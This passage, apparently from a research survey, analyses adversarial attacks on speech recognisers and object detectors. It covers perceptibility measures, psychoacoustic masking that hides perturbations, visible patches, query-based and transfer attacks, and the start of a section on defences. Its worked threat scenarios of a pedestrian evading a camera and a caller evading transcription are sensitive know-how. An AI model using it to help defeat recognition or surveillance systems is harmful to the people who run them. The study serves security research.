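A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If an attack moves every pixel by 10 levels out of 255, the mean squared change is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 decibels (dB). The second measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), multiplies three comparisons:

SSIM = [ 2μμ′ / (μ² + μ′²) ] · [ 2σσ′ / (σ² + σ′²) ] · [ cov / (σσ′) ]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the original pixels, μ′ and σ′ are those of the altered pixels, and cov is the covariance between the two. The factors compare brightness, contrast and structure. The full formula adds small constants and can weight the factors. Suppose a picture of a plain wall has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Adding 10 to every pixel gives an SSIM of 0.995, while randomly adding or subtracting 10 at each pixel gives 0.67. The PSNR is 28.1 dB and the L∞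 is 10 in both cases, although the grain from the random changes is much easier to see than the uniform brightening.

For sound, Carlini and Wagner compare the highest peaks:

relative level = 20 · log₁₀( highest peak of δ / highest peak of x )

A perturbation that peaks at 282 in speech that peaks at 10,000 has a relative level of −31 dB, the average in their first attack. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) uses every sample instead:

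SNR = 10 · log₁₀( energy of x / energy of δ )

Two perturbations with the same relative level can have very different SNRs. One second of this speech has 16,000 samples and a root-mean-square value of 1,500. A buzz that alternates between 282 and −282 throughout has an SNR of 14.5 dB, while a click of 282 in a single sample has an SNR of 56.6 dB. Both have a relative level of −31 dB.

Relative level and SNR also move in opposite directions, since a fainter perturbation has a lower relative level but a higher SNR. Chen and colleagues put both measures in one column headed "SNR", and list Carlini and Wagner's attack there at −15 to −45. A true SNR of −31 dB, within that range, would mean that the perturbation had more than 1,000 times the energy of the speech.

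In decibels, an image change of 10/255 is 20 · log₁₀(10/255), or about −28 dB relative to full scale. This isn't directly comparable to the −31 dB figure for the perturbation in the recording, because the two have different reference points. Relative to 32,768, the largest value a 16-bit audio file can hold, the perturbation's peak of 282 is at −41 dB. Even with matching reference points, the figures wouldn't show which change a person would notice. People may hear a faint hiss in the pauses between words but not under a loud vowel, and a change of 10 levels is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass.

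Abdullah and colleagues argue that the L2 norm is unsuitable for sound because the ear doesn't respond linearly. They report that a tone needs eight times the intensity to seem twice as loud, and that jarring recordings can have a small L2 norm. They are right that the norm is unsuitable, but non-linear loudness is only a small part of the reason. If it were the only problem, a perturbation with a larger norm would still sound louder, so the norm would rank perturbations correctly. It often doesn't, because hearing also depends on a sound's frequency and on what else is audible at that moment.

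### Hiding a perturbation under louder sounds

A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect known as masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard details of a recording that listeners wouldn't hear. In psychoacoustic hiding, the attacker puts the perturbation where those details are.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used MP3's hearing thresholds to attack Kaldi. For each moment and frequency band, the threshold is the level below which a listener shouldn't hear an added sound. The attack scales the gradient in each band by the room left below the threshold, and a setting λ allows it to exceed the threshold by some number of decibels. The team measured audibility by the average excess:

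φ = average over all moments and bands of max( level of δ − threshold, 0 )

The paper has the two terms the wrong way round. The table gives results for speech after 500 optimisation steps. The word error rate is measured against the attacker's sentence, and the signal-to-noise ratio is calculated from successful examples only.

| Allowed excess, λ | Word error rate | φ | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 10.11 dB | 15.88 dB |
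| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB | 17.93 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB | 21.76 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB | 19.38 dB |

The perturbation was faintest at a λ of 20 dB when measured by SNR, but least audible at 0 dB when measured by φ. Listeners' ratings tended to agree with φ. In one test, 27 people rated altered clips of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100 against the original. Of the altered versions, those made at 0 dB had the highest average rating, though only their lead over 40 dB was statistically significant. Clips made with thresholds were rated significantly higher than clips made without them. Listeners still usually preferred the original, and the altered clips came close to it for only one of the nine recordings, which was of twittering birds.

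In another test, 22 people transcribed original and altered speech, with a word error rate of 12.6% on both, and none made out the hidden sentence. The alteration therefore didn't make the original words harder to understand. Transcription accuracy doesn't show whether listeners noticed added noise, though, because people can understand every word of a recording and still hear a hiss over it.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked Lingvo and put masking into the loss:

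total loss = loss for the target sentence + α · average over the bands of max( level of δ − threshold, 0 )

If the thresholds in three bands are 40, 30 and 10 dB and the perturbation's levels are 35, 33 and 5 dB, only the second band is too loud, by 3 dB, so the average excess across the three bands is 1 dB. The attack first looks for a small perturbation that works, with an ordinary limit on its peak. It then removes the limit and minimises the total loss, raising α when the attack succeeds and lowering it when the attack fails. The final perturbation can have more energy than the first one and still be harder to hear.

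All 1,000 attempts produced the exact target sentence. The team then recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed simple checks, and asked the rest to listen through headphones.

| Question | Clean audio | Carlini and Wagner's method | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? | 19% yes | 66% yes | 23% yes |
| Which of two sounds more natural, this one or the clean one? | – | 82% chose the clean one | 66% chose the clean one |
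| Are this recording and the clean one identical? | 85% yes | 24% yes | 76% yes |

If people guess whenever they hear no difference, a 66% preference means they heard a difference in about 32% of comparisons (0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66). "Imperceptible" is therefore too strong for side-by-side listening. But a victim would hear only one version, and for single recordings the difference between 23% and 19% wasn't statistically significant.

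Masking helped much less when the perturbation also had to survive echoes in simulated rooms. Listeners heard noise in 83% of those examples, compared with 6% of clean recordings. In the first study, they had heard noise in 19% of clean recordings. Qin and colleagues think this figure fell because the second study contained obviously noisy examples, which made clean recordings easier to recognise. Percentages from different listening tests are therefore hard to compare, even when the same team asks the same question.

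Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked programs that remove noise from speech. They lowered every threshold by at least 12 dB, to about a sixteenth of the energy or less, because listeners had detected earlier perturbations. They also used masking over time, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones just before and after it. Audio and multimedia experts generally couldn't pick out the altered recordings, although results varied between people and recordings.

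### Measures that imitate a listener

In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues called for measures based on how people hear, and criticised existing listening tests for ignoring differences in listeners' age, first language, hearing and equipment. Chen and colleagues wrote that sound lacks an adequate measure of perception, unlike images, which have L-p norms. The plain wall example suggests that images have much the same problem.

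*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested existing measures against the judgements of 200 listeners on 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ordered the clips as the listeners did. SNR reached 0.26, and the best existing measure, which compares clips using a network trained on music, reached 0.44. The paper's own measure, PAMT, adds a layer trained to account for the kind of perturbation, and reached 0.65.

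This is progress, but PAMT's value for speech attacks is uncertain. Liu and colleagues tested it on music altered by random noise, compression and changes in pitch or speed, rather than on speech with perturbations optimised against a recogniser. Their test also put SNR at a particular disadvantage, because a slight change in speed shifts nearly every sample, which makes the SNR very poor even if the music sounds similar.

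A learned measure is also a neural network that an attacker can fool. Schwarzer and colleagues tried several learned measures as the attack's objective, but the optimiser produced noise that fooled the measuring network. They instead used STOI, a fixed formula that scores intelligibility from 0 to 1. Even then, some targeted attacks scored well without the output sounding like the target sentence.

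Attack papers from 2026 still mostly use older measures. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports an STOI of 0.97 for perturbed speech at an SNR of 27 dB, and a score of 3.0 out of 4.5 on PESQ, a measure of telephone quality. The perturbation was faintly audible as a hiss between words. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), on attacks against detectors of faked singing, reports a lower STOI (0.94) but a higher PESQ score (3.56). It also used 20 listeners with a background in music, who heard clips both alone and next to the original. Abdullah and colleagues had objected to telephone measures because these measures capture faults such as lost packets, which attacks don't cause.

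A perturbation can also be less perceptible than another and still be loud. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports two attacks that raised Whisper's word error rate by 97 and 96 percentage points. It describes the second as much less perceptible, with an SNR of −1.8 dB compared with −11.5 dB, using a version of SNR that ignores overall volume. But at −1.8 dB the perturbation still has about 1.5 times the energy of the speech.

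### Patches that anyone can see

Patch attacks give up on being imperceptible, because the attacker can change only a small part of the picture. They limit where the change is, not how large it is:

altered image = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and the pattern p may take any pixel value from 0 to 255. Limits on the patch's size, shape and position constrain the attacker. If the patch has to work when printed, the printability and smoothness terms also restrict the pattern.

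Measures that average over the whole image are misleading for patches. If the pedestrian's patch of 50 by 50 pixels changes each of its pixels by 100 levels in a picture of 1,000 by 600, the PSNR is 31.9 dB, which is better than the 28.1 dB for a faint change of 10 levels to every pixel in the picture. In tests on Faster R-CNN by Nguyen and colleagues, the visible DPatch also had a better PSNR (36.1 dB) than the much fainter untargeted TOG (32.1 dB).

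None of these formulas measures whether a patch makes people suspicious. Nguyen and colleagues only sort perturbations into perceptible and imperceptible. To find out whether a patterned shirt looks ordinary, researchers would have to ask people who see it, much as speech researchers ask listeners.

### When a transcript counts as a success

Suppose an attacker wants a speech recogniser to output "open the front door" and it outputs "open the front floor". Carlini and Wagner count only exact matches, so they would class this as a failure. The word error rate against the target is 25%, which suggests the attack nearly succeeded. *FAAG* (2022) defines the success rate as one minus the character error rate. The output is two character edits away from the 19-character target, so the attack would score 89% even though it would not open the door.

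Word error rate and sentence accuracy can rank results in opposite orders. Qin and colleagues played clean speech and their masked, echo-resistant adversarial examples through simulated rooms. The recogniser's word error rate was lower on the clean speech (15.4%, measured against what the speaker said) than on the attacks (23.0%, measured against the attacker's sentence). But it got only 31.4% of the clean sentences exactly right, compared with 49.7% of the attacker's. This is probably because ordinary errors are spread thinly over many sentences, while an attack tends to either work completely or fail badly.

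An attack can also have a poor average result and still produce individual successes that an attacker could pick out. Schönherr and colleagues measured an average word error rate of 138% with λ at 0 dB. In a separate test, they checked the transcript every 100 steps, stopped at the first exact match and allowed up to 5,000 steps. At most nine of 100 attempts failed at any setting. The second test is closer to the real threat because an attacker needs only one version that works.

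Neither measure suits a caller who wants to keep a name out of a transcript, because she would need to know how often the recogniser fails to transcribe that name.

### Fooled images and lost accuracy

Papers on object detection often report a fooling rate, the share of images on which the attack succeeded. In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues instead report the percentage drop in mean average precision (mAP), because each paper defines success to suit its own goal. DPAttack, for example, counts an image as fooled only if every bounding box disappears.

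Which attack looks better can depend on how success is defined. Suppose a detector finds all ten people in each of 100 images, with no false detections. Attack A hides nine people in every image. Attack B hides everyone in 50 images and has no effect on the other 50.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate, if every box must disappear | 0% | 50% |
| Fooling rate, if one missed person is enough | 100% | 50% |
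| People missed | 90% | 50% |
| Drop in mAP | 90% | 50% |

Attack A fails completely by the first definition but succeeds completely by the second. Measuring the drop in mAP avoids this problem, and here the drop matches the pedestrian's chance of going unseen. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks don't aim to lower mAP, so a small drop doesn't necessarily mean that such an attack failed.

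Their reason for leaving out fooling rates is convincing for figures copied from different papers, but weaker for their own experiments. They ran all those attacks themselves, so they could have used one definition for each goal, such as the share of objects missed for vanishing attacks and the number of invented boxes per image for fabrication attacks. They do list the false positive rate as a measure of fabrication, but calculating it requires counting the places where the detector correctly reported nothing. An image has no natural number of such places, so the rate depends on how many candidate boxes the researcher decides to count.

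## Attacks without access to the model: queries and transfer

An attacker without the model's weights can send inputs to the target model and learn from its outputs, or compute a perturbation on a surrogate model. Some attacks combine the two.

### Learning from the target's answers

A query attack estimates the gradient instead of computing it. The obvious method is to change one value at a time and watch the score, but a five-second recording has 80,000 samples, so a single step would take about 80,000 queries. It is cheaper to change all the values at once, at random, and repeat this several times. The attacker then moves each value in the direction that tended to improve the result:

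step = average over the trials of (improvement in the trial × random change in the trial)

Suppose a detector reports a person with a confidence of 0.90, and the attacker tries four random changes to two pixels.

| Change to pixel 1 | Change to pixel 2 | Confidence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.97 | −0.07 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.93 | −0.03 |

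The averages are 0.05 for pixel 1 and −0.02 for pixel 2, so the attacker brightens the first and darkens the second by less than half as much. With thousands of pixels and only a few trials, the estimate is much noisier.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of estimate to optimise a patch. Its attack, PatchBandit, receives only the detector's boxes and confidences. It uses simple features, such as closeness to an object and amount of texture, to learn which positions in the picture are promising. It starts with a small patch and enlarges it when progress stalls. The attack counts as a success if the patch lowers the confidence of the picture's top class by at least 0.25 and to 0.10 or less.

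| Detector | Success | Median patch area | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% of the picture | 1,079 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 177 |
| YOLOS, a transformer | 59.1% | 8.3% | 290 |

Some of these figures are doubtful. Elsewhere the paper gives the median for YOLOv5 as 49 queries rather than 1,079, and its combined measure of queries and area implies about 82. The discrepancy affects MohajerAnsari and colleagues' comparison with an earlier attack that needed about 110,000 queries. PatchBandit would need over 2,000 times fewer queries if its median is 49, but only about 100 times fewer if it is 1,079. The paper also lists a confidence drop of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 89.7% when every success requires a drop of at least 0.25.

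Learning where to put the patch seems to have helped little. Without the position features, the success rate rose slightly on YOLOv5 and YOLOS and stayed about the same on Faster R-CNN. A fixed patch of 160 by 160 pixels needed far fewer queries on YOLOv5 (133) and succeeded 71% of the time, but it covered 14.8% of the picture.

PatchBandit optimises each patch for one picture, but the pedestrian would need a patch that also works from other viewpoints. A small test with printed patches suggests that some do. He can't query the camera on the corner, but he could prepare a patch at home if he bought the same product and it displayed its confidence scores.

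Query attacks on speech are harder when the service returns only a transcript, because most small changes to the audio leave the text the same, so the attacker can't tell which changes help. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) states that attacks without gradients had not succeeded against any real recogniser. This is too sweeping, because the paper counts Devil's Whisper, which had worked on commercial assistants, among these attacks.

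### Borrowing another model

A surrogate can be a public model or one that the attacker trains on the target's answers. Chen and colleagues point out that training a surrogate this way is harder for speech than for images, because speech recognisers need much more training data. Devil's Whisper first trained a small surrogate on the target's answers, but the surrogate's examples rarely transferred. It got better results after adding a large open-source recogniser.

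An attacker can also use several surrogates at once. Nguyen and colleagues give the loss for such an ensemble as

ensemble loss = α₁ · loss on model 1 + α₂ · loss on model 2 + …, with weights α that add up to 1

A perturbation that fools several models is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them. CAT and EBAD, two attacks on object detectors, design their perturbations to fool several models. In 2021, Chen and colleagues knew of no one who had tried this on speech recognition.

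### Can a chosen sentence transfer?

The two systematic speech surveys disagree most sharply about transfer. Abdullah and colleagues concluded that examples made with gradients almost never transfer between speech recognisers. Chen and colleagues replied that such transfer is "entirely feasible", even to a commercial service whose design and training data the attacker doesn't know.

Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same audiobooks, changing only the random seed. They picked 98 test recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on them for 1,000 steps, with 11 target phrases such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". They saved both faint examples and louder ones that the attacked copy transcribed with high confidence.

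None of the 17,243 adversarial examples produced its target phrase on another copy of the model, and the target did not appear among the ten most likely transcripts. The examples also failed on nine more copies that shared a single random seed. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to graphics cards, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, so training with identical settings still gives different models.

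They then repeated the test with projected gradient descent, which can push an example well past the point where it first succeeds, and again no examples transferred. They report 239,968 examples, which appears to leave out the 64,293 listed for "open the door".

Many of these examples are versions of the same recording with the same target, so the large totals overstate the evidence. But 98 recordings and 11 target phrases still make 1,078 different combinations. At a transfer rate of 1%, about 11 of them should have worked.

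Transfer did occur when the target was very close to the original transcription. For example, if a copy's second-ranked transcription of "Mary had a little lamb" was "Mary belittled a lamb", the attack used that as its target. Faint examples with second-ranked targets transferred 6.5% of the time and louder ones 40%. The rates fell to 3% and 31% when the target was the third-ranked transcription.

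Chen and colleagues suspected that the failed examples were too closely fitted to one copy of DeepSpeech. They used the same basic attack but added random noise during the optimisation and limited the perturbation to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 hertz, adapting Yakura and Sakuma's method for audio played through the air. They hid each of ten phrases in a two-second clip of a song, ran the attack for 1,500 steps and saved a version every ten steps. They then tested the versions that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 against two later releases and against Microsoft's speech service, through its programming interface and its website.

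| Phrase | Worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | DeepSpeech 0.3.0 | Microsoft, interface | Microsoft, website | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 140 | 120 | 90 | 4.9 to 12.2 dB |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 12 | 75 | 71 | 5.1 to 6.2 dB |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 5.3 to 8.5 dB |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 3 | 3.9 to 7.3 dB |
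| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 69 | 4.9 to 9.3 dB |

The other five phrases didn't transfer. The 141 versions of "where is my car" come from one run on one clip, so they aren't independent successes, and the result is better described as five phrases out of ten. Chen and colleagues also used a lenient test, which a version passed if the phrase appeared anywhere in the top five transcripts from Microsoft's interface or the top ten from DeepSpeech.

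### Do loudness and short phrases explain the difference?

The perturbations in the song clips were loud, with 6% to 41% of the song's energy. Abdullah and colleagues report no signal-to-noise ratios, but in their second experiment they limited the change to any sample to 5%, presumably of the recording's peak. For speech with a peak of 10,000 and a root-mean-square value of 1,500, as in the earlier example, a perturbation that changed every sample by this much would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.5 dB, which is within the range of Chen and colleagues' examples. The attack probably didn't change every sample by the full 5%, so its perturbations may well have been fainter, but the difference in loudness seems too small to explain why none of them transferred.

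Phrase length explains even less of the difference. The phrases that transferred to Microsoft have three or four words, but so do some that Abdullah and colleagues used, including "open the door", "take a picture" and "go to evil website". The lenient scoring doesn't explain it either, because Abdullah and colleagues checked the top ten transcripts too.

Two other differences are more likely explanations. Abdullah and colleagues started from clear speech, so their perturbation had to suppress one sentence as well as produce another, whereas a song clip may contain few or no words to suppress. They also didn't use the added noise and the frequency limit, which keep the perturbation from depending on fragile details.

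"Turn off the light" never worked on the later releases of DeepSpeech, but 87 of 92 versions worked on Microsoft's interface. If the examples exploited a weakness that similar networks share, the later releases should have been easier to fool. Perhaps the optimiser instead put something close to real speech sounds into the song, and Microsoft's recogniser was better at picking them out. Parts of the failed phrases got through, such as "to my home" for "navigate to my home", which fits this explanation. So does the timing of the letters in "weather", which was close to that of synthetic speech in the one-second and two-second clips. A listening test would help to check this. If people can also make out the phrases, the attack is more like a quiet voice under the music than the faint perturbations that Abdullah and colleagues tested.

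Both surveys are therefore right about their own experiments, but Abdullah and colleagues went too far in attributing the failed transfer to an inherent property of speech recognisers. Chen and colleagues showed that transfer is possible, but not how often to expect it. Running Chen and colleagues' attack on the nine copies of DeepSpeech, with and without the noise and on both speech and songs, would show which change matters.

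### What prevents transfer between recognisers

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues removed parts of DeepSpeech one at a time to find out why adversarial examples did not transfer, but the transfer rate stayed at zero. They switched to a tiny recogniser with about 250,000 weights that recognised only the spoken digits from one to nine. They trained five copies and found that 42% of adversarial examples transferred from one to another. Then they changed one thing at a time and retrained the models.

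| Change to the recogniser | Examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers instead of hand-written features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a letter for each frame | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits in each recording instead of one | 4% |
| Images of digits, cut into rows and joined into one long line | 19% |

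If each digit transfers independently 42% of the time, all four transfer 0.42⁴ = 3% of the time, which is about the 4% measured for four digits. By the same calculation, a five-word sentence would transfer 0.02% of the time at the 19% rate measured with 30 words. The length of the answer the attacker wants may therefore explain much of the difference between speech recognition and image classification.

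Recurrent networks also made transfer harder, though they offer little protection against an attacker who has the weights. The image result is weak evidence about ordinary pictures, because flattening the images separated neighbouring pixels and the recogniser then processed the images as if they were sound.

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues noted that most of these obstacles also make recognisers more accurate. They therefore expected real recognisers to keep resisting transferred attacks meant to produce a chosen sentence, but an exception appeared the same year.

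### Recognisers with the same kind of pretraining

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, studied Wav2Vec 2.0, HuBERT and similar models. These models first go through self-supervised pretraining, in which they learn from recordings without transcripts, typically by predicting hidden parts of the input from the rest. They then learn to transcribe from a smaller amount of labelled speech.

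The team altered 85 audiobook recordings at 30 dB, where the perturbation has a thousandth of the energy of the speech. They used Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT together as surrogates for 10,000 steps and kept the version that worked best on a third model. The targets were ordinary sentences such as "what can this mean she said to herself". The table lists some of the models that had no part in making the examples. "Target words" is 100% minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence.

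| Model | Pretrained on | Target words, 30 dB | Target words, 22 dB | Word error rate against the original, 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, extra large | Audiobooks | 80.9% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Data2Vec, large | Audiobooks | 66% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, large | Audiobooks | 50.7% | 49.4% | 100% |
| WavLM, base | Audiobooks and other speech | 21.7% | 22.9% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, large | Volunteers' recordings | 19.7% | 36.1% | 100% |
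| M-CTC | No such pretraining | 7.5% | 3.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech2Text | No such pretraining | 7.3% | 2.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain transformer | No such pretraining | 6.5% | 1.2% | 90.6% |

(The word error rate is capped at 100%. The surrogates were themselves pretrained on audiobooks.)

Louder perturbations helped against most of the pretrained models but not against the others. The small successes against those others at 30 dB may just come from common words that the transcript and the target share. This is further evidence that loudness alone doesn't make a sentence transfer.

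To check that pretraining was responsible, Olivier and colleagues trained Wav2Vec 2.0 without it. Adversarial examples made using pretrained versions reproduced 25% to 47% of the target's characters on differently pretrained versions, but only 7% to 11% on versions without pretraining. The versions without pretraining were also less accurate, which could have distorted the comparison. However, the attack still partly worked on pretrained models that were given only one or ten hours of transcribed speech, and these were no more accurate than the versions without pretraining.

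They hypothesise that a recogniser can transcribe speech using only some of the information in it, so two models may rely on different parts. A model that has to predict the sound itself must learn nearly all of that information, so two such models will have more in common. This fits another of their experiments, in which attacks that added one word, "But", to the start of the sentence transferred between five small recognisers without this pretraining 18% of the time. The models need less in common for a one-word change to transfer than for a whole sentence to transfer.

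The team also left dropout on in the surrogates during the attack. Dropout switches off random parts of a network and is normally used only in training. Without it, the attack worked faster on the surrogate but no longer transferred. The noise that Chen and colleagues added probably helped for the same reason, since both stop the optimiser from relying on details of one model. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* instead aligns the examples with low-level acoustic features.

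Olivier and colleagues found that adding a language model to the pretrained recognisers helped the attacker. The share of correct target words rose by 8 to 17 percentage points because the language model corrected small mistakes in the attacker's sentence.

### Why Whisper resisted

Xie and colleagues tested transfer for their attack on live speech, which is meant only to cause errors. At 20 dB, perturbations computed for Wav2Vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from 2% to as much as 19%. Perturbations computed for HuBERT raised Wav2Vec 2.0's word error rate to at most 12%. Whisper small's word error rate is about 4% on clean speech, and it stayed within about 1.5 points of that in 48 tests with four versions of the attack.

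They conclude that attacks transfer among CTC models but not from these to encoder-decoder models like Whisper. Their results fit this, but other studies suggest that CTC isn't the cause. The nine copies of DeepSpeech all used CTC, and no attacks transferred between them. Wav2Vec 2.0 without pretraining also uses CTC, and it resisted attacks made on related pretrained models to produce a chosen sentence. Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT share self-supervised pretraining as well as CTC, and the pretraining is the better explanation. Whisper differs from them in training data, input features and decoder, so the experiment can't show which of these protected it.

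The attack was also fairly weak because it altered only three seconds of each recording, and Whisper could use the clean speech on either side. Olivier and colleagues altered whole recordings. With a tenth of that attack's relative energy, their examples raised the SpeechBrain transformer's word error rate from 2% to 91%, although that model had no self-supervised pretraining. Nobody in these studies tested those examples on Whisper. White-box attacks cause many errors on Whisper, so its resistance to transferred attacks may not last once attackers include an encoder-decoder model among their surrogates.

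These results are better for the caller who wants to stay out of a surveillance system's transcripts than the dispute over chosen sentences suggests, because she only needs the system to make errors. If she sends a recorded message, she has time for 10,000 steps on several surrogate models. In a live call she would need something like Xie and colleagues' method, which gave HuBERT a median word error rate of at most 56% within the three altered seconds, so the system would probably still catch a name she repeats.

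### Transfer between object detectors

Nguyen and colleagues tested EBAD on seven detectors, using each as the surrogate against every detector as the victim. Seven of the 49 pairs are white-box attacks because the surrogate and the victim are the same model. They used 500 photographs and the same limits on queries and pixel changes as in their comparison of attacks. The table gives the drop in mAP as a percentage of its clean value. The figures for random noise of the same maximum size come from a test on 5,000 photographs.

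| Victim | Attack computed on the victim | Average of the six other surrogates | Most damaging other surrogate | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.4% | 10.0% | 14.0% (RetinaNet) | 5.9% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet | 22.8% | 5.1% | 6.2% (YOLOv3, MobileNet) | 2.8% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 43.4% | 4.4% | 7.6% (YOLOv3, Darknet) | 2.4% |
| RetinaNet | 27.4% | 11.1% | 19.1% (Faster R-CNN) | 5.8% |
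| FCOS | 18.3% | 6.6% | 7.7% (RetinaNet) | 4.4% |
| DETR | 8.0% | 7.9% | 8.8% (RetinaNet) | 5.5% |
| GLIP | 14.9% | 4.6% | 5.3% (FCOS) | 3.3% to 4.1% |

(Darknet and MobileNet are the networks that extract features for YOLOv3. GLIP learned from pictures paired with text, and its noise figures cover four versions.)

With a single surrogate, the attack often did little more damage than random noise. The 42 transferred attacks caused an average drop of about 7%. So detectors don't easily fit the common view that perturbations transfer well between image models but badly between speech models. Sharing a feature network helped attacks transfer between some pairs of detectors, such as Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, but not much between others. FCOS and DETR use the same kind of feature network as those two, and neither lost more than 9% to a transferred attack.

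YOLOv3 with MobileNet was the easiest detector to attack using its own weights and the hardest to attack using a surrogate model. A detector that isn't robust can evidently still resist transferred attacks because it differs from the surrogates.

In the larger test, Nguyen and colleagues computed perturbations on groups of surrogates while EBAD queried RetinaNet as the victim, then tried the images on other detectors. They report testing 26, but their table lists 23. The selection below includes only detectors that were not used to make the images.

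| Victim | Random noise | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | The same two plus FCOS and SSD | YOLOv3 and GLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra R-CNN | 5.2% | 19.8% | 27.6% | 12.1% |
| DETR | 5.5% | 16.6% | 25.5% | 12.5% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 2.4% | 7.0% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| RTMDet, largest version | 3.8% | 7.5% | 9.8% | 7.1% |
| GLIP, large version | 1.9% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Grounding DINO, smaller version | 2.9% | 5.8% | 9.1% | 8.0% |

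Attacks built with four surrogate models reduced the performance of every detector in this table more than attacks built with two. DETR's performance drop was about three times as large as with any single surrogate.

### Are newer detectors more robust?

DETR's results don't support the conclusion by Nguyen and colleagues that newer detectors are potentially more robust. They cite DETR and GLIP, which lost the least when EBAD used their weights. But DETR lost 8.0% when EBAD used its weights and 8.8% to a perturbation transferred from RetinaNet. An attacker who has DETR's weights could also use the RetinaNet perturbation, so a good white-box attack should never do worse than a transferred one. Random noise alone caused a 5.5% loss. EBAD was probably a weak attack on this detector, since the attacks on DETR's attention described earlier removed over 90% of its mAP with a smaller budget.

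With four surrogates, DETR also lost about as much as the older detectors and far more than YOLOv3 with MobileNet. The claim is better supported for RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO, which lost between 6% and 14%. These detectors also lose less to random noise, so some of their advantage comes from tolerating disturbed images in general. Grounding DINO's smaller version lost about three times as much to the attack as to noise, while DETR lost nearly five times as much.

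The choice of surrogates probably explains part of the rest, since all four were older designs. When GLIP replaced Faster R-CNN in the pair of surrogates, the loss rose from 5.8% to 8.0% for Grounding DINO, which, like GLIP, is trained on pictures and text, but fell from 16.6% to 12.5% for DETR. An ensemble of only recent detectors would be a fairer test.

### Small objects

The attack usually reduced average precision most on small objects, those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. With four surrogates, DETR lost 33% of its average precision on small objects and 27% on large ones. The larger version of Grounding DINO lost 14% and 3%. YOLOv3 with Darknet, one of the surrogates, instead lost more on large objects.

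Percentage drops exaggerate this difference because detectors usually find small objects less reliably, even without an attack. For example, a six-point fall in precision is a 30% drop for small objects if they start at 20%, but only a 10% drop for large objects if they start at 60%. Nguyen and colleagues also don't break down the effect of random noise by size, so small objects may simply suffer more from any disturbance.

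The pedestrian might benefit from this when he is far from the camera, but he can't spread a faint perturbation over the whole picture. A visible pattern seems to transfer better anyway. In the simulator, the car pattern described earlier worked slightly more often on other detectors than on the four used to compute it. However, its success rate isn't comparable with a drop in mAP. The attacker could also recolour the whole car, while EBAD could change each pixel value by only 10 levels out of 255.

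## Defences, and why they differ between sound and images

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once an attacker takes it into account. Abdullah and colleagues therefore distinguish non-adaptive attackers, who don't know about the defence, from adaptive attackers, who know both the method and its settings. A useful defence has to stop non-adaptive attackers. If it can't stop adaptive ones, it may still make the attack require far more resources or force the attacker to add noise that people would notice.

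### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the model learns from altered inputs paired with the correct answers. The goal, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it for image classifiers, is

minimise over the weights: average over the training examples of [ highest loss(f(x + δ), y) for any δ within the budget ]

The part in brackets is an untargeted attack. Each training step first uses projected gradient descent to search for a δ that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ. A seven-step attack needs seven extra gradient computations, so training takes about eight times as long. One pass over the 960 hours of audio in LibriSpeech would take as long as ordinary training on 7,680 hours.

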